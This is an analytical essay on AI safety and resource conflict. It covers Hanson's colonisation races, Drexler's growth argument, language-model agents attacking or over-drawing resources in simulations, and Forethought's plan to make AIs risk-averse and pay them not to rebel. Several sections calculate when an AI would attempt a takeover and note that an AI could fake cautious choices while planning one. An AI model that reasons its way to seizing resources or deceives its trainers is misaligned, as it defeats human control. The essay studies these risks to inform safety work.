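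The colonists would also devote vast resources to building sturdier probes. Suppose that one probe in a million survives the journey and that the risk is the same at every point. Halving the risk at each point would let one in a thousand survive, so a colony would accept using a thousand times as many resources on each probe. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire, which consumes the kindling but mostly spares the slow-burning trunks.

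Such a race could use up everything that is quick to gather but leave most of the mass of every star, as a fire can leave tree trunks standing. Hanson does not estimate what fraction of the total the race would use up. He also left for later work whether colonies might establish property rights or coordinate in some other way. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that how our descendants behave at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate.

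Physics may limit the waste even without an agreement. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) considers a group that turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, which gives the probes a speed of √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. Burning half the mass gives about 87% of light speed and burning 90% gives 99.5%, so burning much more mass adds little speed. Faster probes also have to carry more mass for braking, and they risk destruction when they hit dust. Once both sides reach the highest workable speed, neither can get ahead by going faster. In the contest above, if no agent could usefully burn more than 5 units, A and B would together burn 10 units instead of 50.

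This weakens the case for ruinous waste, but rivals at the speed limit might still launch more probes or gamble on riskier ones. Sandberg also notes that the evolutionary pressure Hanson describes requires many short hops, and that probes able to cross between galaxies would give it fewer generations in which to act. He assumes that resources are safe once claimed, because an owner able to convert matter into energy could destroy its holdings rather than let an invader profit from them. If so, the dangerous period is before claims are settled.

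### Would a much larger total make rivals less greedy?

On a human timescale, the total may grow a great deal before anyone meets these limits. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of very large growth should make rivals less inclined to grab a larger share. He assumes roughly logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of an agent's resources adds the same amount of utility. If growth were moderate, rivals would still be strongly tempted to take 90% of the new total instead of half. After thousandfold growth, the difference between those shares would look small compared with the gain from either one, and getting a substantial share at all would matter more.

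A calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose two sides start with equal shares of 1 unit. Each can cooperate and receive half of the enlarged total for certain, or try to take 90% of it and be left with its original half unit if it fails. If the total grows to 1,000, cooperating multiplies an agent's holdings by 1,000, and a successful grab multiplies them by 1,800. For an agent with logarithmic utility, the grab is worth trying only if its chance of success exceeds ln 1,000 / ln 1,800, or about 92%. The last column gives the corresponding figure for an agent with linear utility.

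| Total after growth | Half | 90% | Chance of success needed, logarithmic utility | Chance needed, linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0.5 | 0.9 | Any | Any |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 80% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 92% | 56% |

Thousandfold growth would therefore deter an agent with logarithmic utility from all but the safest attempts to seize resources. An agent with linear utility would still make the attempt at slightly better than even odds, and the first tenfold increase would provide most of the deterrent for it.

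These figures depend heavily on what happens after a failed grab. In the table, an agent that fails forfeits all the growth, so it loses nothing by trying when there is no growth. If failure instead left it with 10% of the enlarged total, an agent with logarithmic utility should try whenever its chance of success exceeds ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73%, whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. Growth therefore deters such agents only to the extent that failure would exclude them from it, and an agent that would still receive a tenth of the total has much less to fear.

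It also matters whether the growth comes all at once. Ten doublings multiply the total by about 1,000, but an agent that considers them one at a time, starting each from an even split, needs only a 54% chance of success for a grab to be worthwhile at any given step. Drexler acknowledges that his argument requires decision-makers to face what is in effect a single decision about a very large expansion. At the historical growth rate he cites, 3.5% a year, the world economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and 200 years to grow a thousandfold. He thinks advanced AI could bring growth on that scale within the period people plan for.

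Drexler's argument is stronger for people because, as he notes in one of his qualifications, their interest in extra wealth falls off even faster than logarithmic utility implies. Under logarithmic utility, going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, but most people on $100,000 would care far more about the first. Power is a harder problem for the argument. An agent that holds 900 units might use them to take the other 100, so whether it holds 500 or 900 affects the other side's safety as well as its comfort. Drexler maintains that good defences could keep the poorer side secure, but he leaves the case for this to further work.

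### Simulations that vary scarcity

AI agents in a simulated world might fight less when resources are plentiful. The best-known experiment of this kind tested extreme scarcity instead. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Agents used 1 unit of energy per step when staying still and 2 when moving, and died when they ran out. The instructions gave them no goal, but told them that they could share energy with nearby agents or kill them and take theirs.

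In the harshest condition, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food. In another version, the researchers added one sentence to tell the model it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked, default | Attacked, "game" | Shared, default | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
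| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

The percentages are less precise than they look. They are all multiples of one-sixth, and the averages and spreads that Masumori and Ikegami report are consistent with six trials per condition. GPT-4o's 83% would then mean five attacks in six trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The apparent effect of the word "game" on GPT-4o would be a change from five attacks to one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text contradicts its table about which version of the prompt eliminated the attacks.

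Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its aggression in the default version reflected a genuine survival instinct. A simpler explanation is that a model continues the kind of story its prompt suggests, and starvation, killing and dying suggest a different kind of story than a game does. The results also do not support their statement that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials.

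Energy in such a world is a number in a prompt, and a model loses nothing when its character starves. Even *The Energy Society* (2026), which deducts energy from agents for the text they generate, uses "survival" only as an analogy. Role-played scarcity can show how a model acts when told about a shortage, though not that the model wants energy for itself. Knowing how it acts is useful if companies put such models in charge of real power supplies.

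The two-agent trials also tested only one level of scarcity. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) varied scarcity in a "Survival Arena", where 16 agents run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food on a small grid. The supply of food stayed the same, but each agent had to consume a set amount of it every turn to stay alive.

| Food each agent paid per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
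|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under medium pressure, but the peak of 29 trades comes from a single run, and there were few trades under the greatest pressure partly because most agents soon died. Early deaths also partly explain why attacks fell from 76 in one of the easiest runs to 19 in the hardest. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from about 12% to 9%. In separate runs under still greater pressure, all social behaviour disappeared and the games ended within 5 to 12 turns.

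The easiest setting was far from peaceful, since at most four of the 16 agents survived it. *TerraLingua* (2026), also a simulated world, recorded more aggression and territorial behaviour when food was abundant than under its other resource conditions, and found that moderate scarcity encouraged coordination. The rules may matter more than the amount of food. When Pasichnyk kept the food cost at its lowest level but let agents reproduce and send messages, there were no attacks in 40 turns. This was again a single run, on a smaller grid.

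Agents can also waste a limited supply without being hostile. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents decide in each round whether to request one unit from a system that could serve only one or two of them. The agents couldn't communicate. An agent scored a point if it requested a unit and the system wasn't overloaded, or if it held back and the system was overloaded. Otherwise it lost a point. With four agents and two units, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

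The coin is a demanding standard, because the researchers told the agents to maximise their own score rather than to prevent overloads. Under this scoring rule, if the other three agents toss coins, the fourth does better by requesting every time. If all four request about 65% of the time, none can gain by changing its rate alone, and the system overloads in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as competent selfish players, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. Even that difference is uncertain because, as Mori and Johnson caution, their 43 runs also varied the agents' assigned personalities and how their choices were randomised.

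They suspect that agents which reason alike from the same recent history tend to make their requests at the same moment. But in the three-agent runs for which they report how correlated the agents' choices were, the correlation was close to zero, so those agents overloaded the system mainly by asking too often. Groups of agents assigned a cautious personality overloaded a one-unit system in 25% of rounds, while groups assigned an optimistic one did so in 89%.

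A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), varied capacity directly, from one to six units for seven agents. When there was less than about one unit for every two agents, populations that combined different models with a simple form of learning overloaded the system more than a basic random population. When capacity was more plentiful, they almost never did. This supports the idea that scarcity changes which agents work well together, but the models were tiny, from the GPT-2 generation, and only predicted the next number in a series.

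Johnson also reports that when there was a single unit, the system overloaded 92% of the time, yet some agents "won" 84% of rounds. Holding back during an overload counted as a win, so in nearly all of those wins the agent must have received no unit.

Overuse remains a problem with newer models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, in three games that set individual gain against the good of the group. When more successful strategies could spread, groups of 64 drifted towards selfish play and poor results in every game. Groups of four stayed more cooperative in two of the games, including the one about a shared resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents that defeat their own goals by drawing too much from a renewable energy supply.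 In an earlier test called GovSim, most groups failed to preserve a renewable resource.

Cooperative results need to be interpreted just as carefully. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups had to contribute enough to a common fund to avert a possible loss, and the researchers varied how likely the loss was. Most of the models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk, including zero. An equal split may just be the obvious response to a prompt that states a target and a number of rounds. To test Drexler's prediction on AI agents, an experimenter would have to vary how much the total will grow and how much an agent would lose from a failed grab, then check whether the agents' choices change.

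## Diminishing, bounded and satiable utility

Drexler's rivals become less greedy because each further unit is worth less to them than the last. Diminishing utility could lead an agent to take a modest, safe share instead of fighting for everything, but it is easy to confuse with bounded or satiable utility. Let u(x) be an agent's utility when it holds x units, and suppose extra units never lower it.

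- Utility is diminishing if each further unit adds less than the one before.
- Utility is bounded if there is some number that u(x) never exceeds, however large x becomes.
- Utility is satiable if there is a finite amount, the satiation point, beyond which further units add nothing.

| Utility of x units | Does each unit add less than the last? | Ceiling | Satiation point |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | No | None | None |
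| ln(1 + x) | Yes | None | None |
| 1 − e^(−αx) | Yes | 1, never reached | None |
| min(x, c) | No, constant up to c and then zero | c | c |
| 1 if x is at least 60, otherwise 0 | No | 1 | 60 |

Satiable utility always has a ceiling, because it stops rising, but utility with a ceiling is not always satiable. In the third row, the positive number α sets how quickly utility approaches 1. With α = 0.01, an agent that holds 1,000 units has a utility of 0.99995 and would still prefer to have 1,001. It might not go to any trouble for the extra unit, but no finite amount would make it indifferent to more.

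Marginal utility can also diminish without total utility having a ceiling. Suppose an agent can keep 99 units or stake them on a 10% chance of a larger prize. If its utility is ln(1 + x), it will gamble if the prize exceeds 10²⁰ units, and it would accept even a 1% chance of a prize above 10²⁰⁰. If its utility is instead 1 − e^(−0.01x), which always stays below 1, the 99 units are worth 0.63 and a 10% chance of any prize is worth less than 0.1, so no prize is large enough to make it gamble.

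A ceiling on utility matters less when resources are finite. Nobody can offer 10²⁰⁰ units of anything if, as Sandberg and colleagues estimated, only about 10⁵² kilograms of matter are within reach. If α is so small that an agent would need a million universes to get near its ceiling, then within this one it behaves almost exactly like an agent with linear utility. Knowing that an AI's utility is bounded therefore tells us little unless we also know how much of its attainable utility it would have after receiving what others can spare.

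### When everyone can have enough

Even satiable agents can have sharply opposed interests. Suppose that A and B must again divide 100 units, and that each needs 60 and places no value on any smaller amount. This is roughly the situation with a training run that needs 60 of a cluster's 100 machines at the same time. An even split is worthless to both, and any split that satisfies one agent leaves the other with nothing it can use.

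If they fight at even odds and burn 20 units, the winner still has 80, more than the 60 it needs, so both do as well by fighting as by tossing a coin for the undamaged stock. Linear agents facing the same fight would both accept any split that gave A between 40 and 60. The agents who need 60 have far more limited wants but less to negotiate about, because their utilities always add up to 1 as long as one of them ends up with enough. Their only common interest is avoiding a war that leaves fewer than 60 units.

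Another 19 units would not help them, but another 20 would end the conflict completely. In general, if n agents have satiation points s₁ to sₙ and the stock is S, everyone can have enough when

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≤ S.

Under this condition, resources can be divided so that every agent reaches its highest possible utility. No agent can then gain from a fight, and any agent that might lose one would be worse off fighting. The result assumes that each agent's share is secure and that no agent cares how much its rivals have, as it would if it wanted to be ahead of them.

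When the satiation points add up to more than the stock, the outcome depends on how utility changes below those points. Suppose A and B each have utility min(x, 60), so every unit up to the 60th is worth the same. A fight that uses up none of the stock is now worth only 30 to each, because the winner has no use for its last 40 units. Both therefore accept any split that gives A between 30 and 70.

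More generally, if no unit is worth more to an agent than an earlier one, the agent will never prefer the gamble of fighting to a guaranteed share equal to what it would win on average. Giving every agent that share peacefully is therefore at least as good for all of them as fighting. This doesn't apply to the agents who need 60 units, because their 60th unit is worth more than the previous 59 together. They could still take turns if the resource is renewed regularly, as daily machine time is, and their work can wait.

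Copying satiable agents can raise their total demand above the available stock. A stock of 100 units can satisfy three agents that want 30 each, but not four. Forty doublings of an AI that wants a trillionth of the universe would produce just over a trillion AIs, which together would want more than the whole universe. An agent that wants only its own 30 units has no obvious reason to create competitors, but a company that earns money from each copy has a reason to make more.

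Whether each copy adds to the demand depends on whose resources its utility counts. If every copy wants 30 units of its own, ten copies want 300 in total. If each cares only that the copies hold at least 30 between them, ten copies want no more than one does. Forethought makes a similar distinction for payments to AI systems. If instances (running copies) of a model care as much about money paid to other instances as about their own, a company can influence all of them by paying one. If they care only about their own money, it must pay each of them. Forethought recommends paying each, since nobody knows in advance which case will apply.

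### How small a share would be enough?

The idea of making AI systems safer by making them easy to satisfy long predates current models. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) suggested that if robustly safe AIs proved infeasible, people might still reduce the danger by building systems that few resources would satisfy. Shulman went further in a conference abstract the following year, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, arguing that very different utility functions, apart from a narrow class of exceptions, all lead to risk aversion in resources. A risk-averse AI that was unsure of winning a conflict would tend to accept a credible offer of cooperation.

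In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon imagined an AI that has an 80% chance of taking over the universe if it tries to escape and will be rewarded if it cooperates. She then considered AIs that want as many copies as possible of a particular genome, up to some number n. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe has room for all n copies, so the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If n is about as many copies as the universe could hold, the AI values the 10% chance a hundred billion times as much as the guaranteed trillionth.

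Her most surprising case is one where n is far larger than the number of copies the universe could hold. Such an AI might stake everything on finding some loophole in physics, such as a wormhole, that leads to vastly more resources. Even if the chance that one exists were only 10⁻²⁰, room for 10²⁰⁰ copies would outweigh anything available by ordinary means. But holding a trillion times as much of the universe does not make an agent a trillion times as likely to find such a loophole. The AI might therefore be fairly risk-averse in ordinary resources, even though it wants a practically unlimited number of copies.

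This argument is ingenious, but it weakly supports the claim that exceptions are rare. It applies only to agents that let probabilities of 10⁻²⁰ govern their decisions. An agent that ignores such remote possibilities and wants as many copies as ordinary matter allows still has close to linear utility.

An AI could also combine an unlimited want with a limited one. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, considered an AI whose utility is roughly

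U = U₁ × (1 + γ × U₂),

where U₁ counts paperclips and U₂, which runs from 0 to 1, is the fraction of distant alien AIs that have built some small, cheap object. The AI cannot build these objects on the aliens' behalf, so it has a reason to use some of its own resources as they would wish in return. With γ = 0.1, raising U₂ by one percentage point increases the AI's utility by 0.1%. An AI with 10¹¹ galaxies would give up about 100 million of them for that. (Bostrom puts the figure at a billion, which does not fit the formula.) Even a millionth of those 100 million would leave 100 galaxies for people, and Bostrom observes that parts of human values are highly resource-satiable, so a little influence over such an AI would go a long way.

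How much an offer achieves depends heavily on how the AI's utility changes with the resources it has. Suppose an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, can either accept a guaranteed share of all future resources or attempt a takeover that gives it everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The table gives the chance of success above which the takeover is the better choice for the AI.

| The AI's utility | Guaranteed a millionth | Guaranteed a tenth |
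|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001% | 10% |
| Linear up to 40% of the total, then flat | 0.00025% | 25% |
| Half linear, half satisfied by a millionth | 50% | 55% |
| Logarithmic | 89% | 98% |
| Satisfied by a millionth | Never better | Never better |

If both the AI and humanity had linear utility, and a conflict destroyed nothing, the game between them would be zero-sum. People probably have diminishing utility, since a tiny fraction of the universe could support a trillion good lives. That makes them willing to negotiate, but a linear AI would still be hard to satisfy. Suppose people offer it half of everything, but there is only a 50% chance that they will keep the promise, and the AI halves the offer's value again because it finds their evidence hard to trust. The offer is then worth 12.5% of the total to the AI, so it would deter only takeover attempts with less than a 12.5% chance of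 success. If people kept their word, they would give up half the future.

When an AI's wants take few resources to satisfy, a formal promise may add little because the AI would probably get what it wants anyway. If an AI had helped people through a dangerous period, one person in a thousand might feel grateful enough to give it a thousandth of their resources. That would be a millionth of the total if those people hold an average share. The greater risk is that nobody could repay the AI, for instance because the company had deleted the model or concealed what it did. Some of these wants also depend on one particular provider. If an AI wants control over all future copies of itself, or wants its original data centre to go on recording high scores for ever, other people's generosity won't help, so its developer's promise matters a great deal.

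Logarithmic utility looks nearly as safe in the table because the figures assume that the total is 10⁵⁴ times the smallest amount the AI can use. A millionth of the total is then 10⁴⁸ times that amount, which gives the AI 48/54 of the utility it would get from the total. If the smallest useful amount were instead a ten-millionth of the total, a guaranteed millionth would give the AI only a seventh of the utility it would get from the total, and it would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were better than 14%.

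Promises can change the decision most for AIs whose wants level off only at a large share of resources, perhaps because they want enough to defend themselves against anyone. A guaranteed 20% would deter an AI satisfied at 40% from gambling at even odds, whereas a guaranteed millionth would have almost no effect on its decision. But large promises are the hardest to believe. The satiation condition also matters more for these AIs, since two that each want 40% could both be satisfied, with 20% left for everyone else, but three could not.

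An AI with mixed wants responds strongly to the first small share of resources it receives and weakly to any more. Once it has a millionth of all resources, each additional 1% of the total raises the chance of success it requires by only half a percentage point.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

These calculations take the AI's utility as given. In June 2026, Forethought proposed that AI companies try to choose it by training their systems to be risk-averse in resources, whatever else the systems turn out to want. The company would also give the AI real money or computing time to spend as it liked, subject to safety checks. An AI that had accidentally been trained to want to fill the universe with paperclips would then have something to lose by rebelling.

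Forethought first considers a paperclip maximiser with linear utility and a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. Rebelling is worth half the universe to it in expectation, so people must offer it more than half to prevent a rebellion, even if it trusts them completely. Most of the universe would then become paperclips, an AI with that many resources might soon be able to seize the rest, and it probably wouldn't believe the offer.

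The recommended alternative is the exponential function, u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Suppose that α = 0.01, that a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, and that the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay as promised. A successful rebellion brings it so much that its utility is practically 1, so rebelling is worth 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). Cooperation is therefore better if

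1 − e^(−0.01x) > 0.5 / 0.51,

which means that e^(−0.01x) must be less than 1/51, and x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393.20. Forethought rounds this up to $394.

More generally, if the AI thinks it would win with probability p and receive payment with probability q, the payment must exceed

(1/α) × ln(q / (q − p)).

Dividing α by 10,000 multiplies the payment by 10,000, from about $394 to about $3.94 million. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, the smaller payment is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day and the larger to about $1,000 a day. A company could easily pay every instance the smaller wage. The larger wage might still be good value for superhuman work, but a million instances that each cared only about their own income would cost a billion dollars a day.

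The formula also shows how the payment changes with the AI's confidence. The last column uses the same probabilities for an AI with linear utility.

| Chance of winning | Chance of payment | Payment needed, α = 0.01 | Share of the universe needed, linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | $70 | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | $82 | 56% |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | $240 | 91% |
| 99% | 99.5% | $530 | 99.5% |
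| 99% | 95% | No payment is enough | No share is enough |

In every row where a deal is possible, the AI thinks payment is more likely than victory. Agents with linear utility must think so too, because they would turn down even the whole universe if they thought a rebellion was more likely to succeed than the offer was to be honored. Risk aversion makes deals affordable if the AI has at least slightly more confidence in being paid than in winning, but it can't make a deal possible if the AI has less. A company can also build up a record of paying $394, which it could never do with half the universe.

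Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be almost sure of winning, in which case no payment would be enough. Salamon had identified the same limit, arguing that deals are possible only if the AI is strong enough to be dangerous but not so strong that escape is a safer bet than human promises. Forethought replies that weaker AIs will probably come first. They would have to consider that an apparent chance to escape might be a test, and people could pay them to reveal any unintended goals or to help make their successors safe. This is a reasonable plan for gaining time, but it relies on companies using that time well and on the weaker AIs doing honest work that people may not yet be able to check. Forethought suggests promising the AIs bonuses, to be paid once people can judge the work.

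Outsiders would find the AI hard to bribe because it cares more about the probability of payment than about the size. If it thinks the company is 51% likely to pay it $394 and a rival is 50% likely to give it the entire universe, it sides with the company. But if the AI came to trust an outsider more than the company, a few hundred dollars would be enough to win it over.

Exponential utility has another advantage over most kinds of diminishing utility. An agent with square-root or logarithmic utility takes more risks as it gets richer, whereas one with exponential utility makes the same choice between two gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million in the bank. A thousand copies of a logarithmic agent might each turn down a favourable gamble but agree that all of them should take it and pool the results, since the wins and losses would mostly even out. Exponential agents that reject each of a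 set of independent gambles also reject the whole set.

### The costs of too much caution

If a company makes the AI's risk aversion, α, too large, the AI may prefer petty theft to cooperation. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. But a more risk-averse AI values the first few dollars so highly that it prefers the safer theft, which happens here once α exceeds about 0.07. So the company could still afford to prevent rebellion if α were 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, but making α even ten times larger would encourage theft. The best protection is again to make payment more certain. If the AI were as sure of its wages as of the theft, it would always prefer the larger sum.

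Exponential utility also has an upper bound but no lower bound. Suppose the AI likes blue paperclips, hates red ones, and has utility 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red. At p = −2,000 its utility is about −485 million. It would therefore give up a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI like this might try to take over just to rule out disasters.

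Forethought replies that the AI would care almost as much about softening a disaster as about preventing it. In its example, the AI faces a 20% chance of 2,000 red paperclips, which only a successful rebellion would remove. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success leaves a 10% chance of the full disaster. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of the full disaster and a 10.2% chance of a disaster in which the AI has spent its payment on 394 blue paperclips. The AI prefers to cooperate because the blue paperclips remove about 98% of the disaster's disutility.

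The calculation is correct, but the margin is tiny, and the reply depends on the AI receiving and spending its wages in the worlds where a catastrophe happens. Forethought similarly acknowledges that if an instruction would raise a very small risk of catastrophe a thousandfold, the AI would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure of being able to use its payment in a catastrophe. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

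### Training an AI to be risk-averse

Forethought suggests some familiar training methods. A company could write risk aversion into the document that sets out how its models should behave, train models on texts that describe AIs as risk-averse, or reward cautious answers to hypothetical choices. It could also add a "steering vector", an adjustment to a model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction.

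Two more ambitious methods involve real payments. In Resource Lottery Training, the AI chooses between gambles, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The company rewards the choice that fits the utility function it wants the AI to have, then carries out the chosen gamble and lets the AI spend the winnings.

However, small gambles reveal little about risk aversion. An agent with α = 0.01 should take the gamble in that example, because its utility is nearly linear over a few dollars. It becomes noticeably cautious only at larger stakes, where it would, for example, take $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100. An agent with α = 0.000001 is almost indifferent between $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, so its choices between lotteries with prizes below $1,000 would look almost the same as a linear agent's. This milder risk aversion would be enough to make deals affordable, but a company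 would have to gamble with much larger sums to teach it.

Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning adds payments to ordinary training, in which an AI earns a numerical reward for performing tasks well. The company sets the payments so that the AI's utility, under the intended function, rises in proportion to its reward. For instance, with α = 0.01 and a suitable scale, the company could pay the AI $36, $92 and $230 for rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The gaps between payments widen because each equal increase in utility requires more money than the last. An AI that cared about money in the intended way would then earn the highest expected reward by maximising its expected utility, so training for skill would also favour the desired attitude to risk.

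But an AI that ignored the payments and cared only about doing the tasks well would earn just as much reward. The method therefore puts pressure on an AI that values money in the wrong way, but gives an AI that is indifferent to money no reason to start valuing it. It also can't teach an attitude to risk when a task has only two possible rewards, one for success and one for failure, because every agent then prefers the highest chance of success. Forethought points out that most training setups already vary the total reward in other ways, such as by penalizing long answers, and suggests that a company could also let the AI bet on its own success.

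The payments have to be in real resources because an AI could be risk-averse about one thing and not another. If a company trained its AI to be cautious about points on a scoreboard, the AI might still want paperclips without limit, and so still have a reason to rebel. Forethought expects that training with real resources would tend to change the AI's goal, because an AI that values paperclips linearly, and understands that money buys them, can be cautious with money only by acting against that goal. This seems plausible for an AI that is not deliberately deceiving its trainers.

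The largest doubt is whether caution learned over small sums would carry over to a chance of ruling the world. Forethought reports that in initial experiments, language models trained to be risk-averse at low stakes remained substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse when asked about astronomical stakes. This is encouraging evidence about how models extend a pattern of choices, but the stakes were hypothetical, and nobody can safely train or test an AI on real opportunities to seize an enormous prize. Training could also have side effects, such as teaching a model to imitate timid or regretful people in general.

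Forethought is optimistic mainly because risk aversion is a simple and forgiving target. Even if training leaves an AI with a strange goal, the plan still works if the AI pursues that goal cautiously. In an earlier experiment that Forethought cites, training GPT-4o on just 32 examples made it choose cautiously between gambles. This suggests that a company could instil the habit early, before a model understands that it is in training or forms long-term plans. If the plans came first, an AI that intended to take over could choose the $40 every time, just like an AI that really preferred it.

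## Whether a satisfiable agent stops acquiring

The condition under which everyone can have enough assumes that an agent stops acquiring when it reaches its satiation point. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that this assumption offers people much protection. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. An online supplement to the book, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, gives the short answer "Probably not" and explains their reasons.

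### One insatiable want

People want oxygen only up to a point. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone on land hoards oxygen canisters. Someone with enough oxygen would probably still accept far more money if it came easily, so their wants as a whole are insatiable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI. Even if the output of one nuclear power station could satisfy nearly all of the AI's goals, a single insatiable goal would make it prefer to have the rest of the universe as well.

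If an agent's utility is a sum of terms, one term that never stops rising is enough to keep the total rising. Suppose there are 100 terms, and 99 of them stop rising by the time the agent holds 30 units of resources. Beyond that point, the total still rises whenever the last term does. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier an AI's goals are, the likelier it is that at least one has no limit. If each of 100 wants had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that all of them were satiable would be only 0.6%.

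In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether an AI would have so many separate wants. It might instead end up with a single strange goal, such as some distorted idea of reward. But his main objection is that one ambitious want doesn't determine what the AI will do. That also depends on how content the AI is with its best peaceful option, how averse it is to rebellious acts in themselves, and how much it minds failing.

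The division of 100 units shows how much the risk of failure matters. Suppose a fight destroys nothing, and 99% of A's utility comes from a want that is steadily satisfied until A has 30 units. The other 1% comes from an extra want that is steadily satisfied up to 100 units. The table gives the smallest share that A would accept instead of fighting, and the smallest share that an agent without the extra want would accept.

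| A's chance of winning | Smallest acceptable share, satisfied at 30 | Smallest acceptable share with the extra 1% want |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 15.1 |
| 90% | 27 | 27.2 |
| 99% | 29.7 | 29.9 |
| 99.9% | 30 | 90 |
| 100% | 30 | 100 |

At even odds, the insatiable want raises A's demand by a tenth of a unit. It leads A to try to take everything only when A's chance of winning exceeds 99.3%, because 30 units already give A 99.3% of the utility it would get from everything. One insatiable want is therefore enough to make an agent try to take everything when the risk is almost zero, but it makes very little difference otherwise.

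Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI so dominant that it has practically nothing to lose by taking over. He hopes to keep AIs of intermediate ability out of that position and use their work to make later systems safe. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with superintelligence, and it is more reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would almost certainly win, so they and Carlsmith are partly talking about different systems.

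The table also supports Yudkowsky's warning in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that you can't infer your unambitious friend would turn down the universe, because nobody has ever offered it to them. An agent with the extra want looks almost the same as a satiable one until its chance of winning passes 99%, and then it demands three times as much.

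### Certainty and defence

An AI with one modest goal could also make endless demands on resources. Suppose it wants a particular car to be red. It can never be certain that its cameras work or that nobody will repaint the car, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to keep spending energy on checks and defences. If it wants to protect the car forever, it also has to consider aliens who might arrive in millions of years.

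But each further precaution is worth less than the one before. Suppose the chance that the car ends up some other colour is 1% divided by the number of units of resources the AI holds. With 1,000 units, that chance is one in 100,000, so all the other resources in the universe could raise the AI's chance of success by no more than that. If a fight for those resources carried a greater risk of losing the car, the AI would do better to leave them alone. It would still gather whatever it could get safely, such as asteroids that nobody else wanted.

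The same goes for distant threats, whose importance also depends on how much the agent values the future. An agent that discounts the future by 1% a year gives an event 10,000 years away a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so only an agent that cares about the very long term has much reason to prepare for aliens.

Leaving people alone could be risky for an AI. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing them would be easier for an AI than monitoring them closely enough to prevent this. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the danger from people to less than one in a billion by using under a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter calculated that several AI police officers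 for every human would use little energy compared with the humans' own metabolism. These replies are persuasive about an AI already in full control, but not about one that has just seized power and is still vulnerable.

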